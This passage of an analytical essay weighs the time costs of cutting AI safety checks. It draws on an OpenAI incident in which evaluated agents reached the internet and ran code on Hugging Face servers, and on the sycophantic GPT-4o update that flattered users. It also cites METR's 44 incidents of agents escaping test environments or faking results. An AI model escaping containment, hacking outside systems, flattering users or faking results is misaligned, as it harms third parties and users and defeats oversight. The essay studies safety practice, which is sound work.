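OpenAI has not published anything that describes a decision to remove a precaution to save time. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs because it considered them the highest-risk work. According to the technical report, the network controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". If these explanations are right, OpenAI had not thought the extra monitoring and stricter controls were necessary.

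Haste may still have contributed. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which relays their account, adds that the models being evaluated ran on a system OpenAI did not monitor by default. These accounts describe a fast-moving company but don't establish why the monitoring was missing.

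The decision to resume cyber evaluations on 7 July looks more like a cut. OpenAI had found a serious compromise two days earlier, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July problem did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. A longer stop would have given them time to find out.

No independent investigator has settled the question. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of the worst incidents.

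The evidence suggests that the gap came more from misjudging the risk than from deliberately sacrificing safety for speed. The incident is still useful for estimating R, because the repairs take as long whatever the reason for the gap. But it is a poor guide to p for deliberate cuts, because managers who choose what to drop would probably start with the checks they consider least useful.

The break-even test also leaves out harm to others, so a cut can save the developer time on average and still be unacceptable. For example, Hugging Face had to respond to an intrusion in which agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, and none of that work appears in OpenAI's schedule.

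### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off". They had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance but had not yet turned that research into tests a model had to pass. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to those results and released the update, a decision it later called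 "the wrong call".

OpenAI had a warning before this release and overrode it. It says it did so because users had reacted positively, and it mentions no deadline, so this is not a clear case of dropping a check to save time either.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took around 24 hours and ended about five days after the rollout began.

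The 24 hours cover only the time it took to remove the update. Users also lost the update's memory improvements and fresher data when OpenAI withdrew it. R for this release should run until a corrected version came out, but OpenAI's account doesn't give that date. The withdrawal was quick because OpenAI still had a working earlier version.

Five days is a short delay for a developer, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

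A missed fault can also lengthen later schedules by leading to new launch requirements. After the withdrawal, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when it couldn't measure them precisely. If such checks add two days to the critical path of each later release, ten releases would take 20 more days in total. Some of that time may prevent further rework, so a planner shouldn't count all of it as lost.

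### Evidence that cuts are often harmless

Short testing windows have often had no visible consequences. For at least seven models released between September 2024 and April 2026, the developer gave an outside evaluator eight days or less, and no developer has publicly reported withdrawing one of these models over a fault that longer testing would have caught. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* reports a source's complaint that OpenAI planned GPT-4o's 2024 launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The original model still stayed in ChatGPT, and OpenAI traces GPT-4o's sycophancy to changes in an update eleven months later.

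If each of the seven releases had carried a one in three chance of rework, the chance of all seven avoiding it would have been only about 6%. This is weak evidence that the risk was lower. The developer may have tested the same model for much longer than the outside evaluator did. We also don't know whether any of the seven windows was shorter than originally planned, or what an evaluator would have found with more time.

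Research on ordinary software gives a stronger reason to doubt that every gate is useful. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim report on four years of surveys with more than 23,000 responses. They asked how software teams approved changes to live systems. Teams that needed approval from someone outside the team, such as a manager or a review board, delivered changes more slowly and took longer to restore service after a failure. Their changes were no less likely to fail. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better.

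A survey of this kind can show that practices and results occur together, but not that one causes the other. Organisations with fragile systems may be more likely to require outside approval. Suppose approval reduces the share of their changes that fail from 20% to 15%, while organisations with sturdier systems have a 15% failure rate without approval. The survey would find no difference between the two groups, even though approval had prevented a quarter of the failures in the fragile one. Teams also report their own results, and may misremember their failures or judge them generously.

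AI safety tests also differ from the approvals in the survey. An outside manager who approves a software change often reads a description of it, while a test of a new model produces information nobody had before. A failed software change is often easy to reverse, as the GPT-4o update was, but restoring an old version of a model doesn't undo a break-in at another company. The share of changes that fail is also a poor guide to rare, very damaging failures.

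The findings apply better to sign-off than to testing. If senior reviewers who haven't worked on a model read only a summary of its test results, their approval may add days without catching anything. A developer could check this by recording how often reviewers changed a decision or asked for a repair. The GPT-4o case partly fits the survey, in that people who worked closely with the model noticed a problem that the formal tests missed.

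### Why nobody can estimate p yet

To estimate p, a researcher would need to know how many checks developers had shortened or skipped, and how many of those cuts led to rework. The public record covers only some of the failures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Nobody has published how many comparable runs had no incident, or which of the 44 incidents followed a cut.

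Looking only at known failures makes cuts seem riskier than they are, because a skipped test that causes no trouble rarely becomes news. Unreported failures make cuts seem safer. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Other failures may remain private or unnoticed.

Developers don't publish their original schedules, either, so outsiders can't tell a test planned for three days from one that managers cut from ten days to three. They also can't calculate t without the lengths of the parallel tasks.

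A developer could start collecting the data itself by recording, for every check it shortens or skips, the planned and actual length, the reason for the change, the float at the time, and any related rework over the following months. An embedded evaluator could verify the records without publishing them. If the true chance of rework were about 10%, estimating it to within five percentage points would take about 140 comparable cuts. No developer releases that many frontier models, so the records would have to include smaller decisions, such as changes to individual evaluation runs, or combine data from several companies.
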